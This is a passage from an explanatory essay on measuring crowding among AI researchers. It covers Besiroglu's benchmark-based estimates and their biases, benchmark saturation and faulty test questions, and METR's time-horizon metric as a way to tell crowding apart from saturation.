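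| Percentage growth, first index | −14% | −6% | −20% |
| Percentage growth, second index | −14% | −6% | −20% |

The two economists have the same data and agree about crowding. They also agree that percentage growth per researcher is falling by 20 percent a year. But the first would conclude that crowding outweighs the standing-on-shoulders effect, and the second would conclude the opposite. The conclusion about which effect is larger therefore depends on the index, even when the estimate of λ doesn't. The two estimates of λ agree only when one index is a power of the other, so using raw accuracy could change λ as well.

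No index of progress is clearly the right one for machine learning. One approach is to track the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Some analysts instead fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the resources used, and obtain from it a single average measure of how much methods have improved. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach fully satisfactory. An innovation may save more computing power in large applications than in small ones, and the computing power needed to beat a narrow benchmark may fall sharply while a broader benchmark shows less progress.

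### Besiroglu's data and results

Most of Besiroglu's 93 benchmarks came from computer vision, where programs interpret images, and natural language processing, where they work with text. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of evidence on research productivity, Clancy mentions 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone, and a third subfield, machine learning on graphs, which deals with networks of connected items. According to Clancy, Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the individual authors who published on each topic in Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and on arXiv, where researchers post preprints.

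Counting authors measures the number of people in the field more directly than counting papers. AI researchers have been publishing more papers each, so the number of papers would have risen even if nobody had joined the field. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* also found that the average number of authors per paper rose in selected AI journals from 1983 to 2023, so the number of papers could understate growth in the number of people involved. However, counting authors gives someone who wrote one paper the same weight as a full-time specialist.

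Besiroglu's main finding was that the marginal returns to researchers declined rapidly. Crowding outweighed a positive standing-on-shoulders effect. Research productivity fell by 4 to 26 percent, depending on the subfield and the version of the model. In the production function, λ and β were both below 1, as in the worked example, though the example's numbers are not Besiroglu's.

According to Clancy, the number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, because improvement per researcher fell. The results for language and graphs were similar. Comparing a chart of author numbers with a chart of benchmark scores shows some of this without any model. The model is needed to estimate how much of the decline comes from crowding and how much from ideas getting harder.

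The range of 4 to 26 percent makes most sense as a yearly rate. If effort grows tenfold and progress is no faster, research productivity falls by about 90 percent in total, far more than 26 percent. A decline of 26 percent a year would reach that total in just under eight years, while a decline of 4 percent a year would take 56 years, longer than most of these benchmarks have existed. The lowest figures must therefore describe subfields that grew more slowly than computer vision, or versions of the model in which progress sped up.

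Two subfields with the same λ and β could be at opposite ends of the range just because one attracted newcomers faster, so the width of the range does not measure how much crowding varied. With steady progress, growth of 35 percent a year in the number of researchers would produce a fall of 26 percent a year, and growth of about 4 percent would produce a fall of 4 percent.

Like Bloom and colleagues, Besiroglu found that the number of researchers grew greatly but progress did not speed up. Bloom and colleagues mostly assumed no crowding (λ = 1), whereas Besiroglu estimated its effect and found it stronger than that of ideas becoming harder to find, at least for absolute gains. If that is right, much of the fall in research productivity on benchmarks came from the number of people working at once, and less of it from a shortage of good ideas.

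Besiroglu also repeated the calculation with the ceiling on scores removed, to check whether saturation explained the decline.

### What could distort the estimates

Besiroglu measured effort by subfield, while progress happened on particular benchmarks. The two can diverge. Suppose that the number of computer-vision researchers grows tenfold while the number of benchmarks they work on grows fivefold. Each benchmark then has only twice as many researchers. If there is no crowding at all and λ is 1 on every benchmark, progress on each will be twice as fast. An analyst who compares the tenfold growth of the subfield with the doubling in speed will find:

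λ = log 2 / log 10 = 0.30

This would look like severe crowding, even though no researchers hindered one another. Methods developed for one benchmark often help on others, so spreading out loses less effort than this calculation suggests. But some of the new researchers surely worked on problems that none of the 93 benchmarks measured.

Clancy considers a similar objection to the evidence on crop yields, that research on corn may be as productive as ever but now aims at other goals, such as resistance to pests. Research effort on corn rose 6- to 20-fold, so the share aimed at higher yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent, which Clancy finds hard to believe. In computer vision, where effort rose tenfold, the equivalent fall is 90 percent. That also seems unlikely, but less so than for corn, because researchers in computer vision can take up an entirely new task within a year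 or two. Even a smaller shift would make crowding look noticeably worse than it is.

Progress also attracts researchers, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed the careers of 3.7 million computer scientists and found 918,862 moves from one broad subfield to another. About 54 percent of these moves were into AI, which gained more people than it lost in every year of the data. Suppose a breakthrough raises growth on a benchmark to 30 percent for one year, and many people join the year after, when growth has returned to 12 percent. A regression would associate the larger workforce with slower progress and produce too low an estimate of λ. The short-run terms can correct for some of this if they cover the right number of years.

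The bias can also go the other way if researchers can tell in advance which problems are about to become easier. They will then arrive just before progress speeds up, and the regression will overstate their contribution by including gains that would have come anyway. Some researchers probably moved into computer vision after 2012 because they expected faster progress, since they could see that neural networks had many untried applications.

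Errors in measuring effort also tend to lower the estimate of λ. If the number of authors rises in one year only because a database added more journals, no extra progress will follow, and additional researchers will seem to achieve little. Erdil and colleagues note that a change in patent law can similarly alter the number of filings without affecting the amount of research, so using filings to measure effort would give a very low λ. Since crowding and poor measurement both lower the estimate, a low value is not by itself strong evidence of crowding.

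Given these problems, Besiroglu's qualitative finding is more credible than any exact division between crowding and ideas getting harder to find. The tenfold rise in author numbers is too large for plausible counting errors to explain. It is much less certain that crowding caused most of the resulting decline. Two of the biases, researchers spreading over more tasks and errors in measuring effort, would make crowding look stronger than it is.

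### Has anyone repeated the study?

No one appears to have published a replication of the study, on the same benchmarks or newer ones. Its results therefore rest on a single dissertation from 2020, before large language models took over most of the field. Both the benchmarks and the community working on them have changed since then.

Four years later, Besiroglu co-wrote the methodological survey by Erdil and colleagues. The survey sets out four ways to estimate the production function, which do not include the error-correction model. The first and simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by that of effort. The second is the logarithmic regression that cannot handle years without progress. The third, maximum likelihood, adds random variation to the production function and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed record most probable. The fourth, Bayesian inference, uses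 the same equations but adds prior assumptions about plausible values, so it can be used with very little data.

The last two methods address sudden jumps in progress, which a standard error-correction model handles badly. Technology often improves this way, as when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, so Erdil and colleagues allow for sudden large gains as well as small fluctuations. Benchmark records also change little for long periods and occasionally leap. In an ordinary regression, a single leap can greatly influence λ, depending on whether effort happened to be high or low the year before.

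Douglas and Verstyuk come closest to repeating the study, since they also combine benchmark results with data on the number of people working in AI. They use a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output is the product of several inputs, each raised to a constant power. The inputs include computing power, which Besiroglu's measure of effort left out. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that the output of patents and publications has doubled about every ten years, and computing resources about every two. They argue that researchers' contribution is also crucial and can be estimated objectively. Because the formula differs, their results neither confirm nor contradict Besiroglu's estimate of crowding.

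*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the simplest method. It measures progress mainly by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Its main estimate, from a benchmark of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, is that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or 1.17 in natural-log terms. Averaging the 1.17 with three estimates of progress in training reduces it to 0.92. The paper measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has been growing by 0.85 to 0.88 a year on the same log scale.

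Dividing 0.92 by either figure gives returns to research effort slightly above 1. Using the GPQA estimate alone would put them above 1.3, so the result depends heavily on the measure of progress. The method cannot detect crowding, because it estimates only the ratio of λ to β.

Lu and colleagues studied ideas instead of scores, using 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as an established idea once it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running. The share of new ideas jumped after each of two breakthroughs and then declined. The first was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current era of neural networks, and the second was the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. After each breakthrough, the number of ideas in use climbed towards a higher limit than before and later fell below it.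 The drop was slight after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer.

Attention narrowed over the same period. Lu and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for the keywords in papers' abstracts, and after decades of staying flat it rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer-science publications grew from 40 to over 55 percent. Lu and colleagues argue that growth economists usually treat difficulty as a property of the ideas themselves, so they consider only the number of researchers and overlook how widely those researchers spread their attention. If so, λ would fall as a field converges on one approach, and an estimate from before 2020 would understate today's crowding.

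That conclusion is tentative. Nouns correspond only roughly to ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in old words or give a new name to an old one. Identifying an idea also takes two years of papers, so the most recent ideas are the hardest to count, and Lu and colleagues consider the data since 2022 too thin to support a definite claim. They did not examine whether progress on benchmarks slowed as attention narrowed. A field might concentrate on one approach because it works best, and improve faster as a result.

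In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from the same production function to study how AI might speed up its own development. They define the technology level by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Unlike Besiroglu, they do not assume that λ and β are constant, because a shortage of computing power or data could change how much additional research achieves.

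Cunningham and colleagues rely on Erdil and colleagues and on a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for historical estimates. They also list the information AI companies would need to publish to improve these estimates. The largest gaps are how fast methods improve inside the companies, how their research spending is split between people and computing power, and how much of the work AI models now do. Besiroglu could count authors because most researchers in 2020 still published their methods. Repeating the study for today's leading models would require figures that the companies keep private.

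## When is a benchmark saturated?

Once the leading scores are close to a benchmark's attainable maximum, they level off no matter how fast methods improve. They level off sooner if the test contains errors or has too few questions.

### Why scores stop rising

Suppose each new generation of models makes half as many mistakes as the last. If the first generation scores 80 percent, the next four score 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent. The technology level, measured as the inverse of the error rate, doubles each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 10 points to 1.25. If the number of researchers stayed the same, the points gained per researcher would halve with each generation.

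The usable range of a benchmark is often narrower than its full scale. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that random guessing scores 50 percent on a balanced test with two possible answers, and that mislabelled examples can keep even the best possible model from reaching 100 percent.

If 3 percent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 percent. A model at 95 percent therefore has about two points left to gain, not five. If a better method halves the model's real mistakes, from two in every 100 questions to one, the score rises to 96 percent and the measured error rate falls by only a fifth, from 5 percent to 4. A score above 97 percent would mean that the model had reproduced some of the wrong answers, perhaps because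 its training data included them.

Luck also affects scores, because a model may do slightly better on one sample of questions than on another. On a 500-question test, a gap at this level would need to be about 2.4 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the two-point gap between the model at 95 percent and the perfect model at 97 is too small. Establishing that gap would take about 740 questions, and establishing a one-point gap, between 95 and 96 percent, would take about 3,300.

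These figures apply when only the total scores are available, as on some leaderboards. Someone who had both models' answers could compare them question by question and would find the perfect model ahead on ten and behind on none, which is very unlikely to be luck.

### Faulty questions

An error rate of 3 percent is not unusual. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, are invalid. The annotations they used in their experiment mark 88 of 997 questions, or nearly 9 percent, as invalid.

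Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues used models' answers to find the suspicious ones. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others. A question that breaks this pattern may be faulty, though it may also test a different skill. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 percent of those questions had real faults. That figure is a poor estimate of how common faults are overall, because it covers only questions the method picked out.

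Some faults were wrong answers in the key. In a Thai exam, software had misread the numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer was missing from the options. Other questions were ambiguous, and even a perfect model will sometimes choose a different interpretation from the one in the key. Many faults were in the automatic grading. One GSM8K question asked for a price, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and more than nine in ten of those had grading faults.

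The attainable maximum therefore depends on both the questions and the grading software. The language model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from top afterwards. A correction like this can raise the record score even when nobody has improved a method. Such corrections may not happen often. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that many benchmark developers accept the need for better measurement but are reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

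Harder benchmarks have similar problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also says its model GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with a score of 98 percent, which implies that the last two percentage points are out of reach.

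### How many benchmarks are saturated?

A benchmark's record can also stay flat when the benchmark isn't saturated. Ott and colleagues distinguish saturation from two kinds of stagnation, one in which methods stop improving and one in which researchers lose interest in the benchmark. Loss of interest is especially misleading for estimates of crowding that count authors across a whole field, as Besiroglu's did, because the count can keep rising after researchers have abandoned the benchmark.

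Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For the 654 benchmarks with long enough histories, they sorted 1,079 records by shape, with a separate record for each performance measure. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time before rising sharply.

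The late risers show that treating a flat record as finished is risky. Of the 619 records in the two groups with long flat stretches, 39 percent eventually rose sharply, and some of the others may have done so since 2022. The shape of a curve can't show whether it has reached a real ceiling, because the highest score so far may not be the highest possible.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) covers 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark stagnated instead of saturated if the top scores are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. Its definition of saturation does not include matching human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from each other.

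To measure saturation, the study takes the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark and calculates:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The study counts a benchmark as highly saturated if the index is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

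That count depends heavily on how the study estimates noise. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The study puts the standard error at 3.4 points and the index at 0.92. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the study would class as low saturation. Even then, the one-point gap between the first and fifth models would be smaller than the 1.4 points needed for statistical significance.

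Recalculating with full test sizes left only 18 percent of the benchmarks in the same one of the study's five bands. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. Using the full test sizes would lower the number of saturated benchmarks.

The index also leaves out the requirement that scores be close to the ceiling. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure whether higher scores are possible. LiveBench, whose developers regularly update the questions, has an index of 0.99 because its top five models are about one point apart, but they score only about 79 percent. The study attributes this to stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room left for better methods.

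### What makes a benchmark last?

The study recorded 14 properties related to saturation, such as a benchmark's age, size and known faults, and tested six hypotheses about what makes benchmarks saturate sooner.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
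| Use of templates | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Source of questions | Experts, crowdworkers, partly or fully automated | Expert-curated less saturated at similar ages |
| Age and popularity | All 60 by age; those with citation data by popularity | Older somewhat more saturated; no clear link with popularity after controlling for age |

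The share of highly saturated benchmarks rose from 43 percent among those less than two years old to 55 percent among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. When the study analysed the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

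Keeping test data private did not appear to reduce saturation. This is surprising, because models can't memorise unpublished questions. One explanation is that developers learn what kind of question to expect and prepare their models for it. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it included only eight private benchmarks, and reclassifying one would change their saturation rate by 12.5 percentage points.

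The evidence for expert curation is also tentative, because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the five fully synthetic ones were too new to judge. The study cites ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an expert-curated benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long use, but models have since come close to solving its second version.

### How quickly a benchmark runs out

François Chollet and colleagues designed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition that uses them, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The highest attainable score should therefore be close to 100 percent, though no one person necessarily solved every puzzle.

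*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. By December, the highest score that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, 18 months after the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly solved the benchmark, scoring 95.8 percent according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

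Competitors with far less computing power made similar progress. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24 percent on a private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, announced on December 4, scored 91.25 percent and that four teams passed 85 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's, because the puzzles and computing budgets differ.

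In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), a competitor, describes an entry that reached 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using a freely available model, four GPUs and twelve hours of computing. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, which suggests that the gains did not come from a single breakthrough. Researchers may crowd each other less when their improvements can be combined like this than when they compete to find a single best idea.

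ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests models on unfamiliar interactive games. Whether it is saturated depends on the test setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7 percent when it can carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserves its reasoning between requests.

Such short lifetimes make crowding harder to estimate. In the worked example of an error-correction model, technology took about 11 years to make half of its adjustment to a rise in research effort. ARC-AGI-2 provided about a year and a half of informative scores, enough for one or two annual observations. No later system can beat GPT-6.2 Astra's score by more than 4.2 points, however many people work on the puzzles and however good their ideas are, so a flat record from here would not be evidence of how productive those researchers are.

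## How can crowding be told apart from saturation?

Crowding and saturation both reduce what each researcher adds to a benchmark's record. The loss from crowding depends on how many researchers are working at once, however much room for improvement the benchmark has left. The loss from saturation depends on how close the scores are to the attainable maximum, so it can affect even a researcher working alone.

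Suppose that three invented benchmarks all follow the same rule:

yearly cut in error = error × 0.05 × √teams

The speed of progress is the proportional cut in the error, meaning the share of questions the best model still gets wrong. This speed rises with the square root of the number of teams, so λ, the exponent on the number of teams, is 0.5.

| Benchmark | Error | Teams | Yearly cut in error | Cut per team | Proportional cut per team |
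|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 16 | 8 points | 0.5 points | 1.25% |
| Nearly solved | 4% | 16 | 0.8 points | 0.05 points | 1.25% |
| Crowded | 40% | 64 | 16 points | 0.25 points | 0.625% |

Each team on the nearly solved benchmark gains a tenth as many points as a team on the baseline but removes the same share of the remaining errors, so the smaller gain is due to saturation. The crowded benchmark has as much room for improvement as the baseline, but each team removes only half as large a share of the errors, and this drop is due to crowding. Points per team are a misleading measure of crowding because they are lowest on the nearly solved benchmark, which has a quarter as many teams as the crowded one.

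The two effects can occur together. On any of these benchmarks, a lone team would cut the error by 5 percent a year, while each of 16 teams would cut it by 1.25 percent. The teams on the nearly solved benchmark therefore crowd each other as much as those on the baseline, and saturation also reduces their gains in points.

### Rescaling the scores

An analyst can remove the effect of the ceiling by measuring progress in the logarithm of the error rate. On this scale, a fall from 40 to 32 percent counts the same as a fall from 4 to 3.2 percent. If progress per team still declines on this scale, and the scale is right, saturation can't be the whole explanation.

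Measured progress can depend heavily on whether a benchmark is scored by accuracy or by error. For accuracy, Douglas and Verstyuk divide each new record by the old one, so a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as an improvement of 1 percent. For error, they use the proportional fall, so the same advance, recorded as a fall from 2 to 1 percent, counts as an improvement of 50 percent. An index that relies on accuracy will therefore rise more slowly as scores approach 100 percent, even if methods are improving as fast as ever.

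Log error works badly on very hard benchmarks, where doubling accuracy from 1 to 2 percent cuts error only from 99 to 98 percent. Many analysts therefore use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of error rate to accuracy, which gives a rise in accuracy from 1 to 2 percent the same weight as a rise from 98 to 99 percent.

But the two scales can give different results. In log odds, the baseline benchmark improves by 0.35 a year and the nearly solved one by 0.23, although they have the same number of teams and improve equally fast in log error. The scores alone don't show which scale is right, so a modest fall in productivity that appears on only one of them is weak evidence of crowding.

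A larger problem is irreducible error, which no method can remove, for example because some of the official answers are wrong. Suppose it makes up 3 of the 4 points of error on the nearly solved benchmark. The teams cut the remaining point by 20 percent, which lowers the measured error from 4 to 3.8 percent. An analyst who ignores the irreducible error will report a cut of 5 percent, making the teams seem a quarter as productive as they are. An analyst who overestimates it at 3.5 points will report a cut of 40 percent, from 0.5 points to 0.3, making them seem twice as productive as they are.

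On the baseline benchmark, ignoring the same three points would only lower the measured cut from 20 percent to 18.5 percent. Rescaling is therefore most reliable, but least needed, when scores are far from the maximum.

### How much did saturation explain?

Besiroglu's dissertation, which estimated crowding on 93 benchmarks, also calculated how research productivity would have changed without the effect of nearing the maximum score. Most of the declines were still at least 10 percent a year, so saturation explained only part of the fall. A decline of 10 percent a year halves research productivity in less than seven years.

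Such a calculation can remove too little of the slowdown caused by saturation. If an analyst assumes that models can reach 100 percent when the real limit is 97, the slowdown that remains will look like falling productivity. This error would matter much less for benchmarks that were far from their limits at the time.

There is some evidence that many were. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, using data that ended in November 2021. They had started with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records are much longer. On both, they examined how the size of an improvement changes as records accumulate. For machine learning they measured improvements in log odds and fitted this equation:

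log (size of improvement number t) = a + b log t + random variation

The slope b determines whether the record is heading for a floor. If b is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that even infinitely many add up to a finite total, and the error approaches a floor above zero. If b is −1 or higher, the total has no limit and the error can fall towards zero. For speedruns the average slope was −0.93, too close to −1 to tell whether there is a floor. For the benchmarks it was −0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46.

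At the average values in Erdil and Sevilla's fit, the first improvement on a benchmark would reduce error from 40 to about 35 percent. The tenth improvement, if it also started from 40 percent, would reduce error only to about 38.6 percent. Returns diminished, but Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign of a floor and concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their best possible scores. They described the evidence as weak. They also expected progress to slow more sharply later, since most benchmarks probably contain some irreducible error.

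The conclusion depends on the form of the equation. Erdil and Sevilla also tried a version in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage, which always implies a floor on the error. If each improvement were 15 percent smaller than the one before, a benchmark that started at 40 percent error with the same first improvement would never fall below about 14 percent. They compared the two versions by predicting the latest improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The average prediction error was 10.6 percent for the power law and 10.8 percent for the alternative, which is too close to choose between them. Predicting no improvement at all gave an error of 16.9 percent. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, so there was little data on later improvements.

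The study also supports Besiroglu's result because improvements became smaller even when measured in log odds, which already allow for the ceiling at 100 percent. Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records was constant or grew slowly, so more frequent records didn't make up for the smaller improvements. Progress on a typical benchmark therefore slowed while the number of researchers was rising. But the equation doesn't include research effort, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from crowding.

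An analyst who repeated Besiroglu's study now would have to check each benchmark's room for improvement separately, because today's benchmarks may be close to their limits. Models have improved greatly since 2021. ARC-AGI-2, for example, stayed challenging for only a short time. Of the 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 14 had a saturation index of at least 0.9, although that index overstates how common saturation is.

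### Comparing benchmarks with different crowds

If two benchmarks have the same error rate but different numbers of researchers, their distance from the maximum can't explain a difference in output per researcher. In the invented example, the baseline and the crowded benchmark have the same error rate, but the crowded one has four times as many teams and progresses twice as fast, which gives the correct λ of 0.5.

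In practice, researchers choose their benchmarks, and they may prefer the ones where progress is easy. Suppose that the constant in the rule is 0.08 on the crowded benchmark instead of 0.05, because its problems are easier. The 64 teams then cut the error by 25.6 points, or 3.2 times as much as the 16 teams on the baseline. An analyst who doesn't know about the difference in difficulty will calculate:

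λ = log 3.2 / log 4 = 0.84

The estimate leaves out most of the crowding. If prestige instead drew researchers to unusually difficult problems, the same method would exaggerate crowding.

Good pairs are also hard to find, because crowded benchmarks saturate faster. After two years at these rates, with the constant at 0.05 on both, the error would be 25.6 percent on the baseline and 14.4 percent on the crowded benchmark. The crowded one would have reached 25.6 percent after about ten and a half months. An analyst could compare the two when each reached that level, but the teams on the baseline would have had another year of faster computers and newly published methods.

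### When researchers arrive or leave

Tracking one benchmark before and after a sudden change in the number of teams avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones. If the number of teams on the baseline rose from 16 to 64 within a year, the rule predicts that progress would double, whereas without crowding it would quadruple. If half of the teams then left the crowded benchmark, each remaining team would remove a larger share of the errors than before. Saturation predicts no such recovery, because the departures would not change the distance to the maximum.

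Researchers usually join or leave a benchmark for a reason, such as a recent breakthrough or poor prospects for further progress, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their numbers. A prize announced for reasons unrelated to recent results, or the closure of a large laboratory for financial reasons, would give a cleaner test. Even then, the researchers who leave may be better or worse than those who stay, and work already under way can produce record scores for months after they have gone.

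In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and observed no strong diminishing returns.

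Estimating λ from this requires knowing how much research effort increased. If it doubled, λ would be 1, and if it quadrupled, λ would be 0.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also argues that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding successful attempts. If this alone would have raised the speed by 20 percent, a fourfold increase in effort would account for only a 67 percent rise, and λ would be 0.37. Outsiders can't check such figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

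### Measures without a ceiling

Some measures of progress have no maximum. For example, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score can keep falling after the best scores have levelled off. But the result depends on the score chosen, and it includes only innovations that help to reach that score with less computing power. A method that makes much harder problems solvable may not reduce the computing power needed to reach the chosen score.

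Chess ratings depend on results against other players, so they have no fixed maximum. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them, whether both are beginners or champions. But there may be a practical limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, even a perfect program couldn't regularly beat a nearly perfect one, and the ratings of the best programs would bunch together.

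METR's time horizons measure AI ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, which used 228 software tasks. METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks and recorded how long they took when they succeeded. It then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted this equation:

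log odds of success = a − b log₂ (human time)

A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. GPT-4's was about four minutes. Since tasks can be any length, a horizon can in principle double indefinitely.

The set of tasks still imposes a limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Within weeks the new set was nearly saturated too. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A ceiling hides further progress on an ordinary benchmark,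 but here it made the estimates too imprecise to tell strong models apart.

In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

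For estimating crowding, the growth rate of time horizons matters more than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about the human times affects both. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be distorted if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but this has not been tested.

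Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a constant number of researchers improved models at a steady pace, the time horizon would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, and research productivity would seem to fall. If laboratories were also hiring during that period, the slowdown would look like crowding.

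Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly from which tasks each model solved, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the horizons from the simpler method. METR's original chart may therefore work well as an index of ability, even where it misstates the length of task that a model can handle. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty will stay the same for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

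*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, points out that the doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (b in METR's equation). If b is 0.5, a model needs to raise its success rate on a given task from 50 to 62 percent to double its horizon. If b is 0.05, a rise from 50 to 51.2 percent is enough. A tiny real improvement can then look like very rapid progress. The study favours measuring the change in success rates instead, but those rates cannot exceed 100 percent, so the ceiling returns.

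### Crowding or harder ideas?

Ruling out saturation does not establish crowding, because ideas may also have become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues, for example, found falling research productivity in computer chips, which have no maximum test score.

Suppose an analyst who has correctly allowed for the ceiling finds that 16 teams once cut a benchmark's error by 20 percent a year and that 64 teams now cut it by 40 percent. The proportional cut per team has halved. If ideas are as easy to find as before, λ is 0.5 and crowding explains the whole decline, but if there is no crowding, λ is 1 and ideas have become half as productive.

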